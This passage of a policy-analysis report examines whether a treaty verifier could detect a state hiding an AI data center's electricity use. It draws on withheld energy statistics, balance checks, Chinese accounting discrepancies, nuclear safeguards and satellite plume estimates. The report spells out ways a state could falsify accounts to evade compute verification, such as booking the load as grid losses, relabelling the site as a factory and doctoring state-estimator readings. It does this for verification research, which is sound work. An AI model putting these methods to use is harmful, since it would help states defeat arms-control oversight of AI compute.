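According to the EIA, Russia consumed only a third of the energy in the oil it produced in 2023. Most of the rest went to foreign buyers, who measured it and kept their own records. Russia uses nearly all of its electricity at home, so foreign records cover little of it. AK&M gives generation of 1,166.4 TWh on the main Russian grid in 2025 and consumption of 1,161.2 TWh, which puts net exports at less than half a per cent of generation.

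If outsiders measured exports perfectly but misjudged domestic use by 10 per cent, their estimate of Russia's oil output would be off by roughly 3 per cent and their estimate of its electricity output by nearly 10 per cent, because Russia exports most of its oil but little of its electricity. China also trades little electricity with its neighbours, so a verifier there would have the same problem.

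A tanker cargo involves a buyer, a shipowner, an insurer and a foreign port, most of them beyond the seller's control, whereas the 1.14 TWh that the 130 MW site uses in a year might involve nobody outside the host state. Russia's power companies do publish their own output, and the nuclear figures seem to match the official statistics. Interfax's *Russian nuclear power plants generate 149 bln kWh of electricity* (2026) quotes the nuclear operator's total of 149.1 TWh up to 7 September, and Rosstat's monthly figures imply about 149.6 TWh for the same date. But the state owns the operator, and Rosstat presumably gets its numbers from the operator. The large hydroelectric company RusHydro also reports its output, but the state holds 62.2 per cent of the company, according to Interfax's *Производство электроэнергии "РусГидро" за 9 месяцев выросло на 10,2%* (2026).

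If Russia stopped publishing electricity statistics, satellites could still provide rough estimates for some kinds of power plants, and the previous year's figures would remain a decent guide to the national total. Outsiders would have no comparable way to replace the regional data-center figures, which come from permissions and readings held by grid companies.

### Governments that withhold data for other reasons

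Ukraine has restricted energy data because Russia bombs its power system. In June 2026 Ukraine's energy regulator published a list of renewable-energy tariffs that had the words "restricted information" in place of details of a solar plant in the Mykolaiv region. The State Statistics Service of Ukraine's *Energy balance* (2025) announces only that wartime conditions have postponed the balance to an unspecified date. Analysts at DiXi Group, a Kyiv research organisation, accept that such restrictions can be justified but want the government to give its reasons. Energy Map's *Closing down information about the electricity market is making it worse* (2025) summarises their warning that withholding detailed trading results creates uncertainty and makes corruption easier.

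China has stopped publishing some statistics when the news was bad. In August 2023 the statistics bureau suspended the youth unemployment rate, which had just reached a record 21.3 per cent, and said it needed to improve the method. It resumed publication in January 2024 with a rate of 14.9 per cent that excluded students. The change may have been reasonable, since a student looking for part-time work is in a different position from a jobless graduate, but it made the new figures not comparable with those for earlier months.

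In late 2021, foreign buyers lost most of another kind of Chinese data, the position signals that ships near the coast send to receivers on land. Local firms had been selling these signals abroad, but within about three weeks the number reaching foreign trackers fell by roughly nine-tenths. There was apparently no public order. The firms were probably being cautious, because new data laws had just come into force. Satellites still received some signals, but they work poorly in crowded harbours, where the land receivers had been most useful. A verifier that buys grid or equipment data from private firms in the host state could lose that data just as suddenly.

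In the United States, EIA lost roughly 100 of its 350 employees during the Trump administration's staff cuts in 2025, and did not publish its *International Energy Outlook* that year. The cuts alone could explain the missing report, but a foreign analyst who saw only that it was missing could not have known whether the reason was a staff shortage or secrecy.

### Is silence evidence of a violation?

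One line of economic theory implies that any silence is an admission. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that if a seller can prove the quality of its goods at no cost, buyers should assume the worst about a seller who offers no proof. The seller with the best goods therefore discloses, the second best follows to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on until only the worst stay silent.

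Electricity records don't fit those conditions. The verifier can't easily confirm what the host state publishes, and even honest governments guard grid data for security reasons. The verifier therefore has to ask how much more often violators withhold data than honest governments do.

Bayes' rule turns that comparison into a probability. Suppose that 1,000 states have promised to limit AI computing and that 50 of them, or 5 per cent, are cheating. These numbers, and all those in the table, are made up for illustration. Suppose also that, with no duty to publish, 90 per cent of cheating states and 60 per cent of compliant ones withhold their detailed electricity data. Then 45 cheating states and 570 compliant ones withhold data, so the chance that a state withholding its data is cheating is 45 out of 615, or 7.3 per cent. The verifier has learned very little, because the chance was already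 5 per cent before the state withheld anything.

| Illustrative case | No duty to publish | Treaty duty to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating states that withhold | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Compliant states that withhold | 570 of 950 | 38 of 950 |
| Chance of cheating if data are withheld | 7.3% | 44% |
| Chance of cheating if data are published | 1.3% | 2.1% |

The result depends on the ratio of the rate at which cheating states withhold data to the rate at which compliant states do. In the first column, these rates are 90 and 60 percent, a ratio of 1.5. Even if every cheating state withheld its data, the ratio would rise only to 1.67. The verifier gains far more when compliant states withhold less often.

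Sometimes the circumstances of a closure make it stronger evidence of a violation. If a province stopped publishing one district's load data a month after workers finished a large substation there, few innocent explanations would fit, and requesting a visit would be sensible. If a government stopped publishing all its regional data during a war, that would be almost no evidence of a violation. A careful violator would therefore stop publishing a broad set of series before building the site, and cite security as the reason.

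### Making publication a duty

Without a treaty, a government may have no obligation to other countries to publish its energy data. Starostina's source at Rosstat explained that Russia's official statistical plan requires ministries to calculate certain indicators but doesn't say whether anyone must publish them. When Russia stopped publishing its oil output, other countries could complain, but Russia had broken no promise to them.

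A treaty could require each side to deliver named data series by fixed dates. Compliant states would then have a strong reason to publish. In the second column of the table, an assumed 4 per cent of them still fail to, perhaps because of a cyberattack or a domestic dispute. The assumed rate for cheating states also falls, to 60 per cent, because some would publish false data instead of withholding it. A gap is now 15 times as likely from a cheating state as from a compliant one, and it raises the probability of cheating from 5 per cent to 44 per cent. Cheating is still less likely than not, but the verifier no longer has to prove what the gap conceals, because the gap itself breaches the treaty.

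Some international organisations already work this way. Members of the International Monetary Fund must supply it with economic data, and in 2013 the Fund censured Argentina for failing to correct its inflation and growth figures. The Fund didn't have to show why Argentina had published bad numbers. However, the article of its charter that requires the data also says that members need not give details that would disclose the affairs of individual people or companies. An AI agreement with that exception would not provide the customer readings that matter most for verification.

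Arms control shows how little a duty to report data can achieve once a state stops complying. In 2023 Russia suspended participation in New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and stopped sending the required data on its forces. The United States could call this a violation without showing that Russia had built too many weapons, but it could not make Russia resume reporting. It responded by withholding its own data.

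A treaty with such a duty would need to cover regional loads and large customers as well as national totals, and to set the length of the metering interval. It should also specify what happens during a war. Ukraine withholds its data because Russia might use them to choose targets, and a state in that position could send the data confidentially to inspectors instead of posting them online. A short period for fixing technical faults would keep minor outages from becoming diplomatic disputes. After that, the verifier should be able to demand a meter reading or a visit, since otherwise a state with something to hide might accept the blame for the missing data rather than disclose them.

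The last row of the table shows that published data are slightly less reassuring with the treaty than without it, because 20 of the 50 cheating states publish under the treaty, rather than five. When withholding data has greater consequences, a cheating state has more reason to publish false figures that look complete.

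## Could a falsifying state keep all its energy accounts consistent?

If a treaty punishes missing data, a cheating state has a reason to publish a full set of false accounts. The links between the accounts might expose the fraud. Power stations burn fuel that somebody mined or imported, and their output has to reach customers, be exported or be lost as heat in the wires. Customers pay for the electricity, factories make goods with it, and burning the fuel releases carbon dioxide. A state that deletes a data center from one account should therefore have to alter several others, and the officials who alter them may leave a contradiction.

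Sinton detected China's missing coal this way, but that gap was about 15 per cent of all the coal the country used in two years. Even a very large data center needs only a tiny fraction of that amount.

### The two balances

In an energy balance for electricity, everything that enters the system in a year must have gone somewhere:

- generation + imports = final use + exports + plants' own use + losses + statistical difference

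Final use is the electricity customers take at their meters, and losses are the electricity that lines and transformers turn into heat. The statistical difference is what remains after statisticians fill in the other entries.

Coal has a matching balance:

- coal mined + imports + coal taken from stocks = coal burned in power stations + other uses + exports + statistical difference

One ratio connects the two balances:

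- coal burned in power stations = coal-fired generation × coal burned per kWh

Chinese statisticians usually give this ratio in grams of standard coal, an energy unit that lets them add up coal of different quality. If a state understates generation but reports the coal truthfully, its power stations will seem to have become less efficient.

### One gigawatt in the books

This method has a better chance of working for a 1 GW site than for the 130 MW site. A 1 GW site could hold about 770,000 H100s and would use 8.76 TWh a year, about 0.09 per cent of the electricity generated in a country that produces 10,000 TWh. At 300 g of standard coal per kWh, roughly the recent Chinese average, the site would need about 2.6 million tonnes a year.

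Officials could hide all of this electricity in the reported grid losses. If the country actually loses 4.0 per cent of its electricity and they report 4.1 per cent, the extra 0.1 percentage point covers 10 TWh. They would also have to delete the customer's account, but they could leave the figures for generation, fuel, trade and emissions unchanged.

China's actual totals give almost the same result. According to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026), the country generated 10,575 TWh in 2025, so the site would account for 0.083 per cent. Thermal power stations, which mostly burn coal, produced 6,327 TWh of that. If officials removed the site's electricity from thermal output but left the coal figures alone, coal use per kWh would appear to rise by about 0.4 g, or 0.14 per cent. The Chinese text of the communiqué lists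 this ratio as unchanged in 2025, so with the false entry it would probably have shown a rise of 0.1 per cent.

Officials could remove the coal from the accounts as well. The site's 2.6 million tonnes of standard coal correspond to about 3.7 million tonnes of ordinary Chinese coal. The communiqué rounds national coal output to the nearest 10 million tonnes, so the published figure might not change.

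China's loss rate has changed by far more than officials would need to hide the site's consumption. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Electricity Balance Sheet* gives transmission losses of 256.8 TWh for 2010, or 6.1 per cent of the electricity available. For 2021, CEIC's *China Electricity Summary*, a data company's compilation of official figures, gives 8,520 TWh of electricity available, and CEIC's *China Electricity Balance Sheet* gives final consumption of 8,194 TWh. The difference of 326 TWh implies a loss rate of 3.8 per cent. If the definitions match, the rate fell by an average of 0.2 points a year. Officials could hide the site's consumption by reporting a fall of 0.1 points in a year when the real fall was 0.2.

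The layout of the Chinese table makes this even easier. In 2010, industry's total consumption exceeded its end use by 256.8 TWh, which is exactly the figure for transmission losses. The bureau evidently counts losses as industrial consumption, so recording a site's electricity as losses instead of factory consumption would not change the published total for industry.

### When would two accounts disagree?

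Suppose a verifier has two independent measurements of a country's electricity, one from power plants and one from customers' meters with an allowance for losses. Each has a standard error of 1 per cent, meaning that it is typically wrong by about that much. If the country generates 10,000 TWh a year, the standard error is 100 TWh for each total and √(100² + 100²), or about 141 TWh, for the difference between them. Including the 1 GW site in one account but not the other changes that difference by 8.76 TWh, which is only 0.06 standard errors.

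The table shows the same calculation for smaller areas, assuming that the verifier raises an alarm when the gap exceeds 1.64 standard errors, which would happen by chance in 5 per cent of honest cases. The figure for Fujian province comes from the Fujian Provincial Bureau of Statistics' *Electricity Balance Sheet*, and the Shanghai figure comes from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's annual power supply report (2026).

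| Area the two accounts cover | Electricity (TWh a year) | Standard error of the difference (TWh) | Site's size in standard errors | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative country | 10,000 | 141 | 0.06 | 5.7% |
| China, 2025 | 10,575 | 150 | 0.06 | 5.6% |
| Illustrative province | 500 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 34% |
| Fujian, 2021 | 284 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 70% |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 209 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 91% |
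| One large substation | 10 | 0.14 | 62 | Almost 100% |

At national level the test is nearly worthless, because a verifier who ignored the data and raised an alarm at random one time in twenty would do almost as well. The test works much better for Fujian and Shanghai if the error in each account is 1 per cent, as assumed. If it were 2 per cent, the chance of an alarm in Shanghai would drop from 91 to 44 per cent. A verifier testing all 31 provincial-level regions would also get one or two false alarms a year. Shanghai took 99.8 TWh, almost half its electricity, from other provinces in 2025, so the supply side of its account depends on readings from long-distance lines that the state grid company operates.

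Even the 130 MW site would stand out at the substation by about eight standard errors. However, the same grid company supplies both the substation readings and the customers' bills, so it could subtract the site's load from both, and the two accounts would agree even though both were false.

Grid operators already have software that could help them keep falsified data consistent. Control rooms run a program called a state estimator, which compares thousands of readings with a model of the network and flags any that don't fit. The simplest version uses the equation z = Hx + e, where z is the list of readings, x the electrical state of the grid, H the network model and e the measurement errors. The program finds the x that fits best and checks how far the readings are from Hx.

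In 2009 the computer scientists Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed how to defeat that check. If someone adds Hc to the readings, for any c, the program's estimate of the grid's state shifts by exactly c and the misfit stays the same. They were worried about hackers, who would have to learn the network model and gain control of enough meters, but a state-owned operator already has the model and controls the meters. In the model, its engineers could set the site's load to zero and reduce the output of a few power stations to match, then release the resulting readings with realistic noise added. A verifier could catch them only by comparing those readings with evidence the operator did not supply.

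### What each kind of falsification changes

Omitting electricity from the generation records creates a contradiction if officials don't adjust related records. If they removed all 8.76 TWh from the output of one power station that generated 10 TWh, but left its coal records unchanged, the station would seem to burn about 2,400 g of coal per kWh, eight times the normal amount. They would have to spread the reduction over many stations or change the coal records too. Recording the electricity as losses would also look abnormal if they did it in a single district. In a district that receives 20 TWh, the loss rate would jump from 4 per cent to nearly 48 per cent, so officials would have to spread the losses across a much larger area.

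| What officials do with the 1 GW site | What they falsify | Where a contradiction could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel it as a factory | Customer's name and industry code | The factory's output compared with its power use |
| Book its electricity as losses | Customer's account and loss figures | Loss rate of the local grid |
| Delete its use and the matching generation | Customer's account and plants' output | Coal burned per kWh at those plants |
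| Delete the coal as well | All of the above, plus coal output, imports or stocks | Records of mines, railways and foreign suppliers |

Relabelling leaves the national figures for generation, losses, fuel, revenue and emissions correct, so no test on those totals can expose it. Comparing a sector's electricity use with its physical output is more likely to expose it. Making a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 13,300 kWh, so a smelter that uses 8.76 TWh a year should produce about 660,000 tonnes. China produced 45.0 million tonnes in 2025, according to the communiqué. If officials labelled the site a smelter but added no metal to the output figure, the industry's electricity use per tonne would appear to rise by about 1.5 per cent. Reported energy use per tonne of aluminium fell by 0.9 per cent that year, and the false label would have turned this into a rise of about 0.6 per cent.

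The owner could report aluminium it never made to correct the ratio. But a real smelter of that size needs about 1.3 million tonnes of alumina a year, and someone has to receive its metal. China also caps its smelting capacity at around 45 million tonnes a year, so officials would have to explain where the extra output came from.

Steel is a safer label for the site's electricity. China made 961 million tonnes of crude steel in 2025, using roughly 550 kg of standard coal per tonne across all forms of energy. Adding the site's electricity would raise energy use per tonne by about 0.2 per cent, while the communiqué reports a rise of 1.9 per cent for the year. Officials could also divide the site among several industries. Aluminium best disguises the site's flat load but is a poor disguise for its annual energy use, and a state that publishes only annual totals doesn't need to disguise the load.

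Plant-level records would make relabelling much harder. A verifier could ask a supposed factory for its records of raw material purchases, rail deliveries, sales and tax invoices, and compare them with its electricity bill. The host state could forge many of these, but not the books of a foreign company that sold a smelter its alumina or bought its metal. The best hiding place is therefore a real factory that trades mostly within the country. If a smelter making a million tonnes a year included the 130 MW site's consumption in its own, its electricity use per tonne would rise by about 9 per cent. An inspector with the plant's records would probably question that increase, but nobody could see it in the provincial totals.

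### China's national and provincial accounts

China has long published two sets of energy accounts, one for the country and one for each province. In *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories* (2012), Guan, Liu and colleagues calculated the country's carbon dioxide emissions from each set. The two totals should have matched, but for 2010 the provincial accounts added up to 9,084 million tonnes, 18 per cent more than the 7,693 million from the national accounts. The difference was larger than Japan's annual emissions.

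Coal made up 71 per cent of the gap. The provinces together reported using 3,910 million tonnes of raw coal, compared with 3,163 million in the national accounts. The statistics bureau officially explained the gap by saying that the two sets of accounts used different factors to convert fuels into a common energy unit. Guan and colleagues pointed out that this could not explain a difference in tonnes of coal, which need no conversion.

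They suspected several causes, including unrecorded small mines, which Sinton had also suspected. Local officials tended to exaggerate economic output and then report enough energy use to match it. At the national level, energy-saving targets created pressure to report less energy use. Provincial GDP figures added up to about 9 per cent more than the national figure, which supports local exaggeration as a cause, but the provincial totals for steel and cement were within about 3 per cent of the national ones.

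So the comparison proved that at least one set of accounts was badly wrong, but not which one or whether anyone had lied. The later upward revision of the national coal figures suggests that the provinces had been right about at least some of the extra coal. *Explaining sectoral discrepancies between national and provincial statistics in China* traces most of the discrepancy to industry and concludes that coverage, collection methods and double-counting cannot explain it. It attributes the discrepancy to weak checks on the provincial statistics offices and the public's limited access to industrial data. These findings make manipulation more plausible but don't identify who changed which number.

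Power stations accounted for only 2 per cent of the gap in raw coal. This fits the better record of China's electricity statistics, but 2 per cent of 747 million tonnes is still about 15 million, four times what the 1 GW site would burn. The gap also varied widely from year to year. It was 10 per cent of emissions in 2003, 5 per cent in 2004 and 18 per cent in 2010, so a verifier could not have subtracted it as a constant error.

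Revisions to energy statistics make old comparisons unreliable too. *Assessment to China's Recent Emission Pattern Shifts* (Guan, Shan and colleagues, 2021) recalculated national and provincial emissions back to 2012 after the energy statistics changed. A verifier would have to redo its own comparisons in the same way, and might find that a suspicious gap had disappeared for reasons it could not check.

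### A balance that closes too well

China's national electricity accounts balance too closely. In 2010 the two sides of the official balance were 4,193.65 and 4,193.45 TWh, a difference of 0.005 per cent. In the statistics bureau's balance for 2009, they differed by 0.05 TWh. Fujian province's accounts for 2021 show supply and consumption of exactly 283.667 TWh each.

Independent measurements don't normally agree this closely. If each side for 2010 had an error of 1 per cent, the chance of a difference as small as 0.2 TWh would be about 1 in 370. Statisticians most likely calculated at least one entry as whatever made the table balance. Many countries do this, and it's a reasonable way to fill in a number that nobody can measure well. But if another entry is false, the calculated entry will offset it and the table will still balance, so nobody will notice.

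Some provincial tables do show a difference. CEIC's page on Shaanxi, an inland coal province, gives a difference of 17.2 TWh for 2010, nearly twice what the 1 GW site would use and more than 80 times the difference in the national table. The figure for 2009 was 17.1 TWh, so the difference probably had a lasting cause, such as the table leaving out exports to other provinces. For Yunnan, in the southwest, CEIC gives 0.5 TWh for 2021 and 0.75 TWh for 2022.

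A steady difference could be useful to a verifier. An extra 8.76 TWh in Shaanxi's difference in 2011 would have been easy to see, even if nobody knew where the original 17 TWh came from. But officials decide what is counted in the difference, and they would be unlikely to include a secret data center.

Comparing totals from different agencies may give a better idea of the real uncertainty. The statistics bureau's generation figure for 2025 is 207 TWh higher than the Energy Administration's consumption figure, which China Information News reported as 10,368 TWh. The gap is 2 per cent of generation, or the annual use of about 24 such sites. Differences in coverage or method are the most likely cause, but the gap is many times larger than the amount a fraud would need to hide.

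### Foreign records and patterns of digits

Trading partners' records helped analysts rebuild Russia's oil figures, but they cover very little of China's electricity. Its imports and exports together came to about 25 TWh in 2010, or 0.6 per cent of its output. Coal records are more promising, since China imported 490 million tonnes in 2025 and the exporting countries recorded what they sold. If the site's 3.7 million tonnes came from undeclared imports, the exporters' figures should exceed China's by that amount. But China imports about 1.3 million tonnes a day, so coal shipped in December that arrived in January could easily produce an equally large difference. A state could also avoid the discrepancy by burning its own coal.

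Comparisons of this kind can reveal deceit when the false entries follow a motive. In 2004 the economists Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product. The more heavily China taxed a product, the further its recorded imports fell short of Hong Kong's recorded exports. Each extra percentage point of tax was associated with about 3 per cent more evasion. Importers seemed to have relabelled some of the missing goods as similar products with lower taxes.

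Fisman and Wei had data on thousands of products and many importers, and tax rates that predicted where the cheating would be. Even so, their evidence did not prove that any single shipment was fraudulent. A verifier looking for one data center has only one false label to find, no tax rate to predict where it is, and usually no foreign record of the electricity.

Digit tests don't require a second set of records. In many collections of numbers that range from very small to very large, about 30 per cent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent begin with 9, a pattern called Benford's law. People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits too evenly. In 2011 Bernhard Rauch and colleagues tested the economic data that European Union governments had reported and found that, among the euro countries, Greece's data deviated most from the law. This was encouraging because EU officials had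 already established that Greece had misreported its budget deficit. However, an unusual pattern can also come from rounding or from the mix of quantities in the data.

The Benford's law test has almost no chance of finding one site. Among 1,000 figures, about 301 should begin with 1, but chance alone will often move that count up or down by 15, so changing a few entries makes no visible difference. If officials cut every power station's reported output by the same 0.1 per cent, the figures would still fit the law, because multiplying them all by a constant does not affect the fit. Relabelling does not change the digits of any meter reading.

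### How nuclear inspectors check the entries

Nuclear inspectors face a similar accounting problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries have diverted uranium or plutonium from civilian plants. For each part of a plant, its inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

- MUF = opening inventory + material received − material shipped − closing inventory

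In a plant that handles liquids or powders, MUF is almost never exactly zero, because scales are imperfect and some material sticks inside pipes. The inspectors compare MUF with the error they expect from the instruments. A MUF much larger than that error needs an explanation, and the inspectors would also be suspicious of a plant that always reported zero.

Even this system has trouble detecting small losses from large totals. For a plant that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, the IAEA expects a standard error of about 1 per cent. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate around 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so the standard error on its annual balance would be about 80 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb. That is only 0.1 standard errors, so its loss would be not much easier to detect than the 1 GW site in China's national accounts.

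The inspectors therefore calculate balances more often than once a year and over smaller areas, watch the material with cameras, and seal containers. Most importantly, they weigh and sample some of the material themselves. If an operator steals plutonium but keeps honest books, the missing plutonium shows up in the MUF. If the operator enters a false weight to hide the loss, an inspector can detect the false entry by reweighing the container.

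The clearest example is from 1992, when North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Laboratory tests on samples that inspectors took at the plant indicated that it had done so several times. When the IAEA asked to inspect two sites that it suspected of holding nuclear waste, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors could not say how much plutonium was missing, but the physical evidence they had collected themselves showed that the declaration was false.

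A gap in the accounts is much harder to interpret on its own, even with inspectors on site. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected over about 25 years, roughly 3 per cent of the total. Officials attributed the shortfall mainly to plutonium in the waste and overestimates of how much the used fuel had contained, and nobody found evidence of theft or diversion.

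Electricity use is harder to recheck than a plutonium stock, because the electricity is gone once the site has used it. The only remaining evidence is the record, the fuel bill and perhaps ash from the burned fuel. An inspector who finds a meter accurate in June still cannot remeasure what the site consumed in March. To replicate what works in nuclear inspections, a verifier would need trustworthy readings taken at the time of use, from instruments it had checked itself.

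### Does the lie become harder to maintain?

Hiding more sites makes a state easier to catch through consistency checks, but less so than defenders of the checks might hope. They can reply that a state might fool the checks once, but not for ten years, at many sites, with hundreds of people involved. In China's national accounts, however, it would take about 51 sites of 1 GW each for the hidden load to reach three standard errors. Together, these would draw more than four times the average load that China reports for internet data services. In provincial accounts, two or three such sites in the same province could be enough to create a noticeable discrepancy, so a careful state would spread them out.

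Falsification gets easier to detect over time only if the errors accumulate. If officials claim each year that the site's coal came out of storage, after ten years the books will be wrong by 37 million tonnes, which someone could check against the actual stockpiles. If they record the site's electricity as losses instead, they only have to overstate the loss rate by 0.08 percentage points each year, which is no harder in the tenth year than in the first, and a false label needs no annual adjustment.

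More years of data also let a verifier average out random errors. In the illustrative province, six years would be enough to raise the site from 1.2 to 3 standard errors if the errors were independent from year to year. For China as a whole, it would take about 2,600 years. In practice, averaging is less useful because statisticians often repeat the same mistakes. A training run could also be over in three months, long before the verifier had enough data.

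Leaks are the strongest part of the reply, but their probability is very uncertain. If 50 people know about an omission and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it in any year, the chance of a leak within ten years is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39 per cent. If relabelling requires only ten people to know, the chance is about 10 per cent. In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated a much lower rate, about four in a million per person per year, from three conspiracies that had come to light. At that rate, even a secret known to 1,000 people would have only a 4 per cent chance of leaking within ten years.

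None of these rates comes from officials hiding a data center in a country that punishes leaks severely. A verifier can more easily influence how many people know about the deception. By demanding records of meter readings, fuel deliveries and factory output from separate organisations, it can force a cheating state to tell more people, even if all the records are consistent.

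## Can satellites measure power generation without the state's data?

Satellites can photograph a power plant without the host state's permission, and the grid company cannot edit the pictures. Satellites cannot measure electricity directly, but a plant that burns fuel also gives off water vapour, heat and exhaust gases, and researchers can estimate its output from each of these. They do so mainly to estimate the plants' carbon dioxide emissions. They often have little other data because most countries do not report what each plant generates, according to the World Resources Institute's *Estimating Power Plant Generation in the Global Power Plant Database*.

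### From a vapour plume to a monthly figure

A coal plant turns less than half of its fuel's heat into electricity and has to get rid of most of the rest. Many plants do this with cooling towers, which release a large white plume of water vapour. Plants that use a wet scrubber to remove sulphur dioxide from their exhaust release a smaller plume from the chimney. A plant usually gives off more vapour when it generates more electricity.

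Couture, Alvara and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes*, explain how Climate TRACE, a coalition that publishes emissions estimates for individual sites around the world, uses these plumes:

1. Analysts mark the cooling towers and chimneys of each known plant on a map.
2. They collect images from three sets of satellites. PlanetScope, a commercial fleet of about 130, photographs most places daily and shows details about 3 metres across. Europe's two Sentinel-2 satellites pass every five days (10 metres), and the American Landsat 8 passes every 16 days (30 metres).
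3. Machine-learning models judge from each image whether the plant is on or off, and estimate its capacity factor, which is its actual output divided by what it would produce running at full power all the time.
4. Another model combines these estimates into an average capacity factor for the previous 30 days.
5. Multiplying the average by the plant's capacity and the number of hours gives the electricity generated. A 1,000 MW plant with a capacity factor of 0.6 generates 432,000 MWh in 30 days.

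Climate TRACE then converts the electricity into carbon dioxide, but a verifier could stop at the fifth step.

The researchers trained the models on plants in the United States, Europe and Australia, where public records show output at least hourly. They used 74 plants with cooling towers and 99 with wet scrubbers, all of at least 500 MW and burning mostly coal. They applied the models to 1,042 plants in 41 countries, including China. These are 3 per cent of the world's power plants but emit about 32 per cent of the carbon dioxide from plants that burn fuel.

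The table compares the models' typical error (the root mean square error) with the error from assuming an average capacity factor for every plant. The first four rows are for 30-day averages and the last two for whole years.

| Plants tested | Number | Typical error of the models | Error from assuming an average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers, from the training set | 73 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Cooling towers, other plants | 104 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
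| Wet scrubbers, from the training set | 97 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Wet scrubbers, other plants | 4 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| India, whole year | 50 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Türkiye, whole year | 8 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The images help, but the errors are large for verification. An error of 0.15 at a 2,000 MW station is 300 MW, more than twice the load of the 130 MW site. Over a year, the typical error for one plant was 1.75 TWh, while the site would use 1.14 TWh. The models also tend to give estimates near the middle of the range, so they underestimate plants that run near full power, as a plant built for a data center probably would.

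Plants beside rivers and coasts often have no cooling towers. They pump in cold water and return it warm, and Landsat 8's thermal camera can detect the difference. In *Towards Tracking the Emissions of Every Power Plant on the Planet*, Couture, O'Connor and colleagues tried to tell whether 36 such plants were on or off. Their best model scored 0.63, on a scale where always guessing "on" scores about 0.5 and perfect answers score 1. The best model for plants with cooling towers scored 0.81.

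### Training on honest records

Researchers train the models on data from countries with reliable records, then use them to estimate output in countries without such records. This assumes that a plume of a given size indicates roughly the same output in Inner Mongolia as in Ohio. The assumption could fail because hot, dry air can make a plume disappear, and a plant may have different equipment from what the database lists.

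Plants' daily routines matter too, because all three sets of satellites pass overhead in the morning. The models were trained to estimate a month's output from mid-morning pictures, and American and European plants make up 93 per cent of the training set. If Chinese coal plants turn down in the morning as solar farms start up, and run harder at night, the models will underestimate their output.

The result for India is encouraging because none of its plants were in the training set. But for the four wet-scrubber plants outside the training set, three of them in Türkiye, the models underestimated capacity factors by 0.25 on average. Part of this error may have come from plants switching off their scrubbers, which removes the plume while the plant keeps generating. Checking the models in China would require accurate output records for Chinese plants, which the verifier lacks.

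Official data also enter Climate TRACE's estimates at a later stage. Climate TRACE's *Bełchatów Power Station* (2024) explains that the coalition blends the models' predictions with average capacity factors drawn from country-level data. For plants with neither a cooling tower nor a wet scrubber, it uses the average alone. Blending is reasonable for climate research because it reduces random error. But if a host state had falsified its national figures, blending would shift the estimates toward the false figures. A verifier should use the predictions from the images without this adjustment.

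### The check on American plants

*Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions* (Gurney, Aslam and colleagues, 2024) compared Climate TRACE's estimates with Vulcan, a database that Gurney's own laboratory builds from US chimney measurements and fuel records. The comparison matched 1,791 American plants for 2019, and Climate TRACE had used machine learning for only 65 of them.

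| Climate TRACE's method | Plants | Mean difference from Vulcan | Standard deviation | Within 20 per cent of Vulcan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning on images | 65 | −1.1% | 46.4% | 28 (43%) |
| National average capacity factor | 1,726 | −50.0% | 117.7% | 151 (9%) |

The mean error was only −1.1 per cent because the errors at the 65 plants nearly cancelled out. The standard deviation matters more to a verifier interested in one plant, since an error of 40 or 50 per cent at a single plant would not be unusual. The errors could well be larger in China, because these 65 plants were in a country that supplied much of the training data.

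Gurney and colleagues attribute the much larger differences at the other 1,726 plants mainly to the national averages. Climate TRACE gave gas plants a capacity factor of about 0.33, but almost a third of the gas plants in the comparison had a capacity factor of about 0.02 because they ran only when demand was high. The average would make estimates for these plants too high, so it explains the wide scatter better than the negative mean difference.

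An average capacity factor cannot show whether a particular plant is running. If Climate TRACE applied a factor of 0.33 to the 1,445 MW of gas turbines at Southaven, which have neither cooling towers nor wet scrubbers, it would estimate an output of 477 MW even if every turbine were off.

Northern Arizona University's *NAU scientist raises questions about Al Gore-founded global climate pollution database* puts Vulcan's own errors at about 15 per cent. The 2024 paper discloses that Gurney owns shares in a company that distributes Vulcan data. Neither fact comes close to explaining a standard deviation of 117.7 per cent.

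Climate TRACE has since begun publishing monthly estimates and released its June 2026 figures in late August (Climate TRACE, 2026). That is quick enough to help with a training run lasting several months. It is less clear whether the estimates for individual plants have improved. Gurney, Aslam and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the accuracy of the Climate Trace global vehicular and power plant*, report "both improved and degraded convergence" in an updated comparison of power plants and still advise caution.

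The two groups' public dispute has mostly been about cars. In May 2026, Gurney's team reported that Climate TRACE underestimated vehicle emissions in American cities by about 70 per cent. According to RSE Magazine's *Pourquoi votre trajet quotidien en voiture pollue bien plus*, the coalition acknowledged a software bug in 2025 but said it had since been fixed, which would reduce the gap to 6 per cent for large cities. That reply was about road traffic and does not settle the question of power plants.

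### Measuring the carbon dioxide itself

Other satellites measure carbon dioxide directly. Their instruments split reflected sunlight into its wavelengths. Carbon dioxide absorbs some of these, so the missing light shows how much of the gas lies between the ground and the satellite. NASA's OCO-2, launched in 2014, measures carbon dioxide to better than 1 part per million (ppm), but each pixel covers up to about 3 square kilometres and the satellite measures a strip only 10 km wide. OCO-3, a similar instrument on the International Space Station, can map an area of about 80 by 80 km around a target.

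To turn a plume into an emission rate, analysts first subtract the carbon dioxide normally present in the surrounding air. They add up the extra mass in the plume and estimate how quickly the wind is carrying it away:

- emission rate = extra mass × effective wind speed ÷ plume length

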